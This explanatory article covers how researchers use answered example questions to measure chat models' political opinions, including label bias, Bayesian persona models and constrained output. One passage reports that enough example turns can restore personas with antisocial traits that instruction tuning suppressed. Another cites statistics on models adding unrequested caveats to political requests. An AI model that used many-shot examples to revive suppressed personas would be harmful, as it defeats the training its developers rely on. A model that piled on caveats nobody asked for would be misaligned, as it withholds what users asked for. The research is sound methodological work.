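# Using answered example questions to probe the opinions of chat models

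## Why researchers put answered questions before an opinion question

Hundreds of millions of people ask chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude political questions, and researchers in computer science and political science want to know which way the replies lean. They usually borrow questions from opinion surveys. Some researchers put other questions, with the answers already filled in, before the survey question and leave only the survey question for the model to answer.

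A researcher might write a short prompt with four questions, each with an instruction to respond "yes" or "no", and fill in the assistant's replies to the first three. The user asks whether the retirement age should rise to 67, and the assistant replies "yes". The user asks whether the federal government should spend more on health insurance subsidies, and the assistant replies "no". To a question about building new nuclear power stations, the assistant replies "yes". The user then asks whether innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures, and the prompt stops where the assistant's reply would begin, leaving the model to write it. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) used the retirement, insurance and security questions in a much longer prompt built from a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire.

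An example turn is a question with its answer, and the target question is the one left unanswered. The answer format is the set of permitted replies and the form they must take, which here is "yes" or "no" and nothing else.

### What the model receives

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, although the chat window shows separate messages. Software joins the messages in order and puts a marker before each to show whose turn it is. The text may begin with a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the developer or the researcher. It ends with the marker that opens the assistant's next turn, and the model continues from there. The text doesn't record who wrote the earlier assistant turns, so a reply that the researcher typed looks the same as one that the model generated.

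The model continues the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After the four-question prompt, it might give "no" a probability of 0.55 and "yes" 0.35, with the remaining 0.10 spread over all other tokens. A chat application draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers with access to the probabilities can read them directly. Haller and colleagues did this, adding up the probabilities of spelling variants such as "Yes" and "YES". If a company does not disclose the probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the replies.

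How much the example turns matter depends on how far the developer has trained the model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it is likely to follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with another question, such as one about the capital of Germany (Timoneda, 2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*). Developers then train it further on prompts paired with good responses, and usually on human ratings of its replies. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers "Paris", a fact the base model had already learned.

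This further training also changes the opinions a model expresses. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave both versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, a psychological questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base version scored within the human range on good, safe and alive, while the instruction-tuned version scored below that range on all three. They relay one account in which a base model has learned to imitate many personas, meaning speakers with their own traits and views, and the later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant.

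Example turns work on both kinds of model through in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour but not its weights (the numbers set by training). The change is drastic for a base model. Haller and colleagues asked the base versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo, another open model, yes/no questions without examples, and "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens. Answered questions give such a model a pattern to continue.

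A prompt with no example turns is called zero-shot, one with a handful is few-shot, and one with dozens or hundreds is many-shot. The prompt above is few-shot, and the Swiss one, with sixty example turns, is many-shot. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found that zero-shot prompts were by far the most common. The researchers who added an example or two mostly wanted to show the model the expected form of reply.

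### Survey items as prompts

Much of the current practice goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew had already asked thousands of people each question, so the collection included the distribution of human answers for the US public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups.

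The researchers wrote out each question with its options on lettered lines, often with a last letter for "refused". They then measured the probability the model gave each letter as the next token. Suppose a model puts 0.30 on A, 0.15 on B, 0.10 on C, 0.05 on D and 0.02 on E, the refusal, and spreads the other 0.38 over tokens that are not options. To get the opinion distribution, the researchers would divide each of the probabilities for A to D by their sum, 0.60, which gives 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. They would calculate refusal separately, as E's share of the total for all five letters (0.02 out of 0.62, or about 3%).

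To compare this with the public, Santurkar and colleagues needed a measure that respects the order of the options, since "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. They chose the Wasserstein distance, $\mathcal{WD}$, which is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. With $N$ options the largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the match on one question is

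$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{human}})}{N-1}$$

and the overall score is the average over all questions. If the public in the example split evenly, 25% to each option, the distance would be 0.67 steps and the match 0.78.

Dividing by the sum hides how little probability the model may have given the answer options to begin with. The researchers checked and found that the answer letters together received at least 30% on average, which they judged reasonable. For some models, though, more than half of the probability could still be on something other than an answer.

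They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off people. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which doesn't match the spread of answers in any real group of people. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) still used much the same method in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reading token probabilities from eight models of the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families.

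Most of the OpinionQA work was zero-shot, but the researchers used answered questions in two places. To steer a model towards a group, they sometimes put an answered Pew question, such as one about party affiliation, before the target question to describe a speaker. In a separate robustness check, they put a dummy item first, with placeholders for the question and options and the answer "C", which showed the format without expressing an opinion. The three answered questions at the start of this section both demonstrate one-word replies and suggest a speaker who wants later retirement, lower subsidies and more nuclear power. Much of the difficulty with example turns arises because real questions can hardly show a format without also describing a speaker, or the reverse.

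### What goes wrong when the question stands alone

The most familiar problem is that the model declines to take a side. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. When they did not require the models to choose, three of the four GPT models never picked an option. A typical reply began "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were flat refusals.

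Models in 2026 still show this mixture. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports results for five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on requests to argue one side of a political issue. They refused 1% to 10% of the time, but added unrequested caveats or counterarguments in 27% to 42% of cases. Refusal rates also depend on the model and on how the user raises the subject. According to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations that asked directly for its opinion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.8%. When the user argued a position instead of asking for one, refusals fell to 1% or less in every model.

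Missing answers do more harm because they don't occur at random. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about shutdown, memory loss and similar matters, but had to drop three of them, including Claude, from the main analysis because too few of their replies were usable. Any average over the other five therefore describes only models that answer such questions.

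Other replies address the question but don't fit the options. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models for percentages on the 2024 US presidential candidates, and some returned loose prose or invented extra categories that the researchers could not map onto their scheme.

A valid reply can also be meaningless. Some models tend to give a certain reply, such as "no" or "A", whatever the question says, and this label bias can be mistaken for a political view. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked the first option listed on the Political Compass, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to +10, regardless of what the propositions said. The replies of the smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, were nearly as meaningless. It chose "strongly" agree or disagree on nearly 80% of items, yet its choices pointed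 left as often as right and libertarian as often as authoritarian. Averaged over different option orders, its score was near the centre, which could be misread as a moderate position. Example turns don't always remove label bias. OLMo's base version answered "no" in all 1,222 trials that Haller and colleagues ran, even after sixty answered questions.

Perhaps the most damaging fault is that rewording a question can flip the answer even when the meaning stays the same. In a zero-shot test by Haller and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards "no" on the statement that innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures, but towards "yes" on the statement that a person who has committed no crime need not be anxious about them. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they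 asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions.

These models are older or smaller, but newer evidence suggests the problem may remain, though it concerns larger changes than a synonym. Hung asked models about the same fifteen outcomes in five question formats. Of the variance in preferences between models, 87.6% depended on the format, and only 12.4% would have stayed the same across formats. Hung studied what models prefer for themselves, so the figure may not apply to politics.

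### What the answer is supposed to measure

A prompt effect is a change in the model's answer caused by how the researcher presents the question or by what comes before it. Whether a prompt effect spoils the measurement depends on what the researcher wants to measure, and studies of "model opinions" have at least four different aims.

Some researchers want to measure a chat model's default answer, the distribution of answers it gives with no example turns and no assigned persona. To do this, Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked eight models each survey item separately, ten times, with no system prompt. Example turns make the form of the replies more consistent but may also shift their content, so a researcher who adds them when measuring the default answer has to show that the shift is small.

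Researchers may also want to know how a model answers as an assigned persona, such as a Democrat or a tax accountant. A label alone does not always produce all of the persona's views. When Debevc and colleagues assigned an "authoritarian left" persona, the seven models above the smallest size gave left-leaning answers on 74% of economic items but authoritarian answers on only 48% of social ones, about what chance would give. Example turns give the model a set of definite answers from the persona, so it does not have to infer the persona's views from the label alone.

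A researcher may instead want to predict how a particular person would answer a question. The example turns give the model that person's answers to other questions as evidence. Because the person has already filled in the survey, the researcher can judge the model by how accurately it predicts their actual answers.

Lastly, researchers use answered questions to measure a model's lean relative to a human population, which is how far its average answer is from the average answer of real people. They take the example turns from many respondents, one after another, so that no single person's politics determines the result. Haller and colleagues call their version Questionnaire Modeling.

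The last two aims are easy to confuse because they can use identical prompts. On the security question, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B predicted 71.9% of individual Swiss politicians correctly, but its lean was 0.0 because its average probability of "yes" equalled the share of politicians who had said yes. A lean of zero also doesn't show what the model would answer by default. Haller and colleagues warn that a large model with little bias in this sense may still be biased when it has no context.

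## How earlier answers change the next one

An answered example shows the model what form a reply should take and also suggests who is speaking, and either can affect the next answer. A researcher measuring the model's default answer wants it to copy the form and ignore the speaker's politics, while a researcher simulating a respondent needs it to use both. The first experiments on this used tasks with right answers rather than opinion questions, which makes it easier to see what a model takes from an example.

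### Which replies are allowed

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether a model learns a task from the correct answers in its examples. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, and put 16 answered examples before each test question. In one condition every example had its correct label, and in another they drew each label at random from the permitted set, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative".

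The random labels lowered scores surprisingly little, by 0 to 5 percentage points depending on the model. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and scores mostly stayed well above those without examples. The six models ranged in size from 774 million parameters to 175 billion (the original GPT-3).

The researchers then changed other features of the examples one at a time. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by another 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text, as it does in opinion studies. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered them by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. When the examples contained only texts or only labels, the model did no better than with no examples, and sometimes worse.

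One explanation is that the model has already learned in training to associate glowing reviews with the word "positive", so the examples mainly have to show which answers are allowed, what kind of text to expect and how texts and answers alternate. A model can learn this from a few examples. Four helped a good deal, and going beyond eight added little.

There are good reasons to doubt that opinion questions work the same way, and some of them come from the same kind of task. If opinion questions did work that way, the content of the example answers would hardly matter. A researcher could fill them in at random, and sixty answers from a socialist would have the same effect as sixty from a conservative.

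### The dispute over labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* reports averages over many datasets, but *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) shows that the effect of wrong labels varies enormously between datasets. It tested different shares of correct labels in the examples across 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each additional 1% of wrong labels, or about 30 points from all correct to all wrong. On some datasets, accuracy rose slightly as the share of wrong labels grew, while on a hate-speech dataset GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did about 80 points worse with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

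On many of the datasets with a flat slope, the model barely beat guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower its accuracy much. Imbalanced labels also explain part of the steep slopes. If nine in ten examples are labeled "not hateful", corrupting the labels also changes how often each label appears. Balancing the examples on the imbalanced datasets reduced the slope, but it was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and 0.31 for GPT-J.

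The paper's most telling test replaced meaningful labels such as "positive" with letters or numbers, each always standing for the same label. The models did better with these than with real labels assigned to the examples at random. They can't have known beforehand that, say, "B" stood for a good review, so they must have learned it from the examples.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Min and colleagues also found drops of nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial phrases and nearly 10 points for GPT-J on classification when every label was wrong. Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model uses the pairing because, unlike reversed labels, they contain no consistent pattern to follow.

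In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B eight examples with swapped labels. The model's average accuracy on eight datasets was 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with correct ones and 52.8% with swapped ones. On film reviews, accuracy fell from over 90% to just under 50%, and about half of the replies followed the swapped labels. Eight examples were evidently enough to disrupt the labels' usual meaning but not to reverse it. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more success, with all the tested models able to learn swapped labels from examples on tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

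Sometimes a model's answer depends almost entirely on which replies appear in the examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight short labelled descriptions, followed by a description of a dog to label. With a balanced mix of "dog" and "cat" labels, the models labelled 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions correctly. With eight "cat" labels, no model got more than 12% right, and four got none. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, got 42% right when one of the eight labels was "dog", but failed completely when all eight were "cat".

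Even made-up labels had this effect. When Liu used five of them, such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Chat models did much the same when the prompt was plain text. When the prompt used proper chat turns instead, the gap between uniform and balanced labels shrank to 18 points in Llama 3.2 3B, although this varied between model families.

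This matters for opinion surveys because a respondent who rejected eight proposals in a row would produce a prompt in which every example answer is "no". If the model also answers "no" to the next question, that might reflect the respondent's politics or only the repeated "no" in the prompt.

### Who seems to be speaking

An answer to an opinion question gives information about the speaker, even though no answer is correct, because some people are more likely than others to say "yes" to later retirement. Several groups of researchers have described in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which each piece of evidence shifts the odds between competing hypotheses. Here each answered question is evidence about which of the possible speakers is answering.

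Suppose there are only two, the usual assistant and a fiscal conservative. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Before any example turns, the assistant has a prior weight of 0.9 and the conservative 0.1. For a chat model, the prior should strongly favour the assistant, because the developer has trained the model to answer in that voice.

Now the researcher adds an example turn. Suppose the conservative would give the answer shown with probability 0.9 and the assistant with probability 0.3. The answer is three times as likely from the conservative, so each such example triples the odds in the conservative's favour. They start at 1 to 9 and rise to 3 to 9 after one example, 9 to 9 after two and 27 to 9 after three. The updated weights are called the posterior, and the conservative's weight is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 after one, two and three examples.

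The posterior then determines how likely the model is to give each answer to the target question. If the conservative would again give the conservative answer with probability 0.9, and the assistant with probability 0.3, the model's probability of giving it is the average of the two, weighted by the posterior. This is 0.36 with no examples, 0.45 after one, 0.60 after two and 0.75 after three. It can't exceed 0.9 however many examples are added, because even the conservative sometimes answers differently.

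An answer that both speakers would give equally often doesn't change the odds of who is speaking, but it still shows the model the format. In principle, a researcher who knew which questions the likely speakers agree on could use them to demonstrate the format without suggesting a persona.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula for how the next answer depends on the number of examples, $n$:

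$$p(\text{persona's answer}) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn}}$$

Here $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the priors of the persona and the alternative (0.1 and 0.9 above), and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities that each would give the answer shown (0.9 and 0.3). The constant $K$ lets an example count for more or less than one full update. With $K=1$ the formula reproduces the figures in the worked example, while with $K=0.5$ four examples have the same effect as two with $K=1$.

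Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included yes/no personality questions. For each model and task, they built 50 prompts that nearly filled the model's context window and recorded the probability of the expected answer at every example. The formula's average error was 16.3% of the mean probability. Three rival curves that don't assume Bayesian inference had errors of 16.0% to 16.8%, so the good fit doesn't show whether the models are Bayesian. Arora and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference.

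The formula is more useful for separating a persona's prior, or starting weight, from the model's ability to imitate it. The researchers compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning had lowered the prior of personas with antisocial traits. With enough examples, the posterior still rose to its ceiling in both versions. On this reading, instruction tuning makes some personas unlikely at the outset but doesn't remove them, and a set of answered questions can make them likely again.

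Their experiments on small models trained from scratch partly support that reading. The training text came in equal shares from five artificial sources, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected. Modest further training on one source mostly changed the priors. But training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, a common way of tuning chat models, also changed the probabilities within each source. So in some chat models, tuning may change what the model can imitate as well as what it is likely to say.

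### When the persona takes over

For an opinion study, the practical question is how many example turns it takes before the persona's answer becomes more likely than the opposite one. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for this. It compares a persona $c$ with its complement $c'$, meaning any behaviour that doesn't fit the persona. For a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule in logarithms is

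$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the log of the prior odds. It doesn't depend on the examples, so we write it as a constant, $b$. It is negative if the model initially assigns the complement the higher probability.

The second term is the evidence. Suppose every example answer fits the persona, and each one counts against the complement by the same fixed amount. The evidence would then grow in proportion to $N$, the number of examples. In practice, earlier studies had found that later examples count for less than earlier ones, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount, $N^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ for the strength of the evidence, the log odds become

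$$\log o(N) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The researchers also assume that the persona always gives its own answer and the complement never does. The probability of the persona's answer is then simply the probability of the persona, which comes from the log odds through the logistic function:

$$p(N) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha})}}$$

The persona takes over when the log odds reach zero and the probability reaches one half. Setting $b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}=0$ and solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

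$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The table below shows this for illustrative values, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, which make the evidence equal to the square root of the number of examples. One persona starts out very unlikely ($b=-4$) and the other only somewhat unlikely ($b=-1$).

| Examples, $N$ | Evidence, $\sqrt{N}$ | Probability of persona's answer, $b=-4$ | Probability of persona's answer, $b=-1$ |
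|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

With $b=-4$, sixteen examples raise the probability of the persona's answer from 0.02 to exactly 0.50, and any more of the same kind make it the more likely answer. Someone who tried only four would see the probability rise to 0.12 and might conclude that the examples were harmless. With $b=-1$, a single example is enough to reach 0.50. The crossover is also very sensitive to the prior. With these values of $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, changing $b$ from $-4$ to $-8$ moves the crossover from 16 examples to 64. If $b$ is positive, there is no crossover because the persona's answer is more likely from the start.

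To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used collections of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. For example, the persona "interest in science" would answer "yes" to a statement expressing a love of experiments and "no" to one expressing boredom with them. In each collection, half of the persona's answers were "yes" and half were "no". This guards against the problem Liu found, since a model that only repeated one reply would match the persona about half the time.

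The examples were ordinary user and assistant turns, with every question answered as the persona would answer it. The researchers tested 25 numbers of examples, from none to 128, and drew 100 random sequences for each. Their main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The five main personas included "believes life has no meaning". A further set, which included interests in science and music, began with higher priors.

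As the formula predicts, the probability of the persona's answer rose slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off. Across the five main personas, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out data was 0.98 for Llama and almost as high for the other two models. For the personas with higher priors, it was 0.87.

The full experiment also varied activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards or away from a persona. The complete formula has an extra term for the strength of that push, and the 0.98 comes from testing it on strengths that the researchers had left out of the fitting. They had already fitted the formula to data from the same model, persona and numbers of examples at other strengths. So the result is good evidence that the curve has the right shape, but it doesn't show that a researcher could predict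 the crossover for a new persona, or for 128 examples after trying only eight.

Bigelow and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the persona much earlier, after only a few examples. If that holds for larger models generally, the few examples that many researchers add just to show the format may be enough to make the model answer as a different persona. In their sentiment task with swapped labels, the model learned the new labels but needed far more examples than it had for the personas. That may explain why Krishna Kumar, who stopped at eight examples, saw confusion instead of a clean reversal.

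### How literally to take the Bayesian account

Some researchers reject the idea that in-context learning is Bayesian. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information, as with coin tosses. The learner's current forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each outcome. Suppose a learner gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, which would change to 0.70 after a "yes" and 0.45 after a "no". The weighted average is $0.60\times0.70+0.40\times0.45=0.60$, so the learner satisfies the property. Across three experiments, they found that language models violated it. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

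Another objection, from Liu, is that a Bayesian learner should learn nothing about dogs and cats from a set of varied nonsense labels, yet the models answered with nonsense. But a Bayesian learner could have inferred a different task, "reply with one of these odd words", and carried it out, which seems to weaken the objection. However, if a researcher may add a new hypothesis whenever the model does something unexpected, the Bayesian account will fit almost any result and predict very little.

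*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a change of speaker. It measures a model's surprisal (how low a probability it assigns to each token) on text written in character, under a prompt that assigns the matching role and a plain prompt that assigns none. Surprisal on the opening tokens was much higher under the plain prompt, but its running average approached that of the role prompt over several dozen tokens. The paper speculatively interprets this as a posterior moving from the assistant to the character. However, a model that only adapted to the writing style would probably produce a similar curve, and a running average keeps falling for a while after the underlying gap has closed.

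For most opinion studies, the Bayesian account is probably best treated as a good approximation of how the average answer changes. It gives researchers useful things to check, such as how far the model's default answer is from the persona's and whether a few more examples would move the model to the persona's answer. It doesn't show that the network computes priors and posteriors.

### Where real respondents don't fit the formula

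Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's probabilities averaged over 100 sequences for each number of examples, and they note that it fits these averages better than the raw data. An average of 0.50 might mean that every sequence left the model undecided, that half of them switched it completely to the persona and the other half had no effect, or that the model was answering "no" to everything. A researcher with one fixed set of example turns has only one sequence and can't tell from the average curve how that sequence affects the model.

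The researchers also chose favourable personas, ones they expected the models to learn almost perfectly within 128 examples. Each persona had only one alternative, whereas a survey respondent may be conservative on taxes, liberal on immigration and undecided about nuclear power, and several quite different speakers could have given the same ten answers. The models are a narrow group too. The three main ones have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the fourth has 70 billion, and all four date from 2024. The fitted values of $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ may not hold for a chat model of 2026 and would need to be measured again.

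Perhaps the biggest difference is that every example answer in the persona experiments fit the persona, whereas real people are less consistent. The derivation covers mixed answers, though the experiments didn't test them. It subtracts the number of answers that contradict the persona from the number that fit it, then applies the discount. With the illustrative values above and $b=-4$, sixteen examples of which twelve fit and four don't give evidence of $(12-4)/\sqrt{16}=2$. The probability of the persona's answer is then 0.12, the same as after four examples that all fit. With eight on each side, the evidence cancels and the probability stays at 0.02.

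## Fixing the answer format: examples, instructions or constrained output

A researcher who only wants a chat model to reply "yes" or "no" rarely needs example turns. A base model needs them, but an instruction-tuned model will usually follow a written instruction, and OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a setting that restricts replies to the required form. Even a few answered questions may move a large model towards another persona, so it makes sense to start with methods that put no opinions in the prompt.

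### Getting a usable reply without examples

The simplest method is a written instruction such as "Only answer with the label", but how well it works depends on the model. Röttger and colleagues tried four wordings, the most forceful warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral 7B v0.1 gave a valid reply every time, while two versions of GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models obeyed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. These models date from 2023. Newer ones probably follow instructions better, but researchers still have to count the invalid replies.

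Another method is to read the probabilities of the permitted replies, as Santurkar and colleagues did with OpinionQA. This is easy to get wrong, because "A" and "A" with a space before it are different tokens. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that reading one instead of the other could change the chosen answer on more than half of the questions.

Researchers can also score the whole text of each option, such as "A. Strongly agree", by its perplexity, which is low when the model finds the text likely. Shen and colleagues turned the perplexities into shares with

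$$p_i = \frac{1/\text{ppl}_i}{\sum_j 1/\text{ppl}_j}$$

If two options had perplexities of 2 and 3, their shares would be 60% and 40%.

With constrained output, the researcher writes a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted reply. It might require a single field called "answer" whose value is "yes" or "no". At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the schema, and the model picks from those that remain.

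Finally, the researcher can let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards. This is closest to how people use chat models, but the classifier needs checking too. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared several classifiers on replies to OpinionQA questions. Simple text matching was right 55% of the time. A Mistral model was right 35% of the time without examples, 72% with four, and 99% after training on about 1,000 hand-labelled replies. Examples carry little risk here because they go to the classifier, not to the model whose opinion the researcher is measuring.

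Timoneda used two current models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as judges. Both labelled and scored every answer. Timoneda averaged their scores, dropped answers that they labelled differently, and compared the judges' output with hand codes for 700 pilot answers. Dropping answers makes the scores cleaner but may remove the most ambiguous ones, so the share dropped is worth reporting.

### Which method best predicts real answers

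*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, with 32 million replies generated by eight methods. Each prompt described a real survey participant and asked the model to predict that person's answer. The questions covered voting in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, plus seven Pew items on social and cultural change. The ten open-weight models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the ten were Qwen models with reasoning mode switched on, so they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

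The table shows each method's gain in F1 over reading the first token's probabilities. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a method recovers people's answers, counting rare answers as much as common ones. The last column shows how well a model's answers agreed when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their full text with letters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

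| Method | US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 | Pew 2021 | Agreement, 32–70B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| First token, only valid options allowed | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.06 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Schema with one choice | +0.15 | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.02 | 0.74 |
| Schema with reasoning, then a choice | +0.14 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
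| Schema with a percentage for each option | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.22 | +0.01 | 0.60 |
| Free text, classified as one option | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.04 | 0.76 |
| Free text, classified as percentages | +0.11 | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.69 |

The schema with one choice did best on all three votes. Its gains over the first-token method were large, as that method scored only about 0.04 on the 2017 German vote with Llama 3.1 8B. On the Pew questions the differences were small, and reasoning or free text did slightly better. Free text took far more computing time, and the Qwen models' reasoning mode didn't consistently help.

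On three of the four surveys, asking for percentages came closest to the spread of human answers within a group, such as women or the residents of one state. On the US vote, however, its advantage over first-token probabilities was not statistically significant.

The schema did much better than a first token restricted to the same options. Ahnert and colleagues suggest this is because filling in a form resembles the tasks used in instruction tuning, while the token probabilities of tuned models are a poor guide to how people answer.

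These results support using constrained output to simulate a persona or predict a respondent's answers, where the output can be checked against real answers. They are much weaker evidence about a model's default answer. Ahnert and colleagues leave open whether the findings carry over to studies of the models' own leanings. A schema might work very well for predicting a Texan Republican's answer, yet push a model with no assigned persona into an opinion it would not otherwise express.

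### Why the first token can disagree with the answer

A chat model often starts its reply with something other than the answer. In an invented example, the permitted replies are A to D, but the model gives "I" a probability of 0.92 because it is about to write that it has no personal opinions. It gives C 0.03, A 0.01, and B and D 0.005 each. If the researcher divides each letter's probability by their total of 0.05, C appears to have 60% support. The researcher would then record a clear preference for C, even though the model was about to decline to answer.

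Wang, Ma and colleagues compared each model's most probable answer letter with its written answer on 414 OpinionQA questions. The two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The rate was lower for larger models, falling to 13.3% for the 70B version, and stricter instructions reduced it for most models. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

Mondorf and Wang's *Tutorial* gives good examples of the other causes. A Llama 2 model that was told it came from the South began its answer with "Oh my goodness, bless your heart!" and only later chose option A. A Mistral model that was asked for a single letter picked both C and D.

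Written answers may also be more stable, but this is less clear. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options of knowledge questions and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy, which is 0 when the answer never changes. For Llama 2 7B, entropy was 1.04 with first tokens and 0.68 with written answers. For a Mistral model whose first token and written answer rarely disagreed, it was 0.52 with both methods. Written answers therefore seem to improve stability mainly when the first token doesn't reflect the answer the model goes on to write.

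Shen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in reading a model's answers from its text rather than from its first tokens on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Scoring the whole answer option was the most stable method, but the answers from every method changed with the prompt's style and the order of the options.

Reasoning models produce their reasoning before the answer, so Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after the reasoning. The token-probability methods still produced more invalid replies with these models.

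### How a valid reply can hide a refusal

Reading the probabilities of the answer letters always produces an answer, even when the model would have refused. In the OpinionQA test, Llama 2 7B refused in as many as 51.4% of its written replies. A strict instruction can also produce answers from a model that would otherwise have refused. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models generally refused more when the prompt did not force a choice. With the least strict prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 54.64% of the time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive.

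Röttger and colleagues object on principle to forcing a model to choose an answer. They argue that if a model would not normally take a side, the side it picks under pressure is weak evidence about the model. Researchers can reasonably ignore this objection when they use a model to predict a survey participant's vote, because the model is guessing somebody else's answer. The objection is much more serious for studies of a model's default answers.

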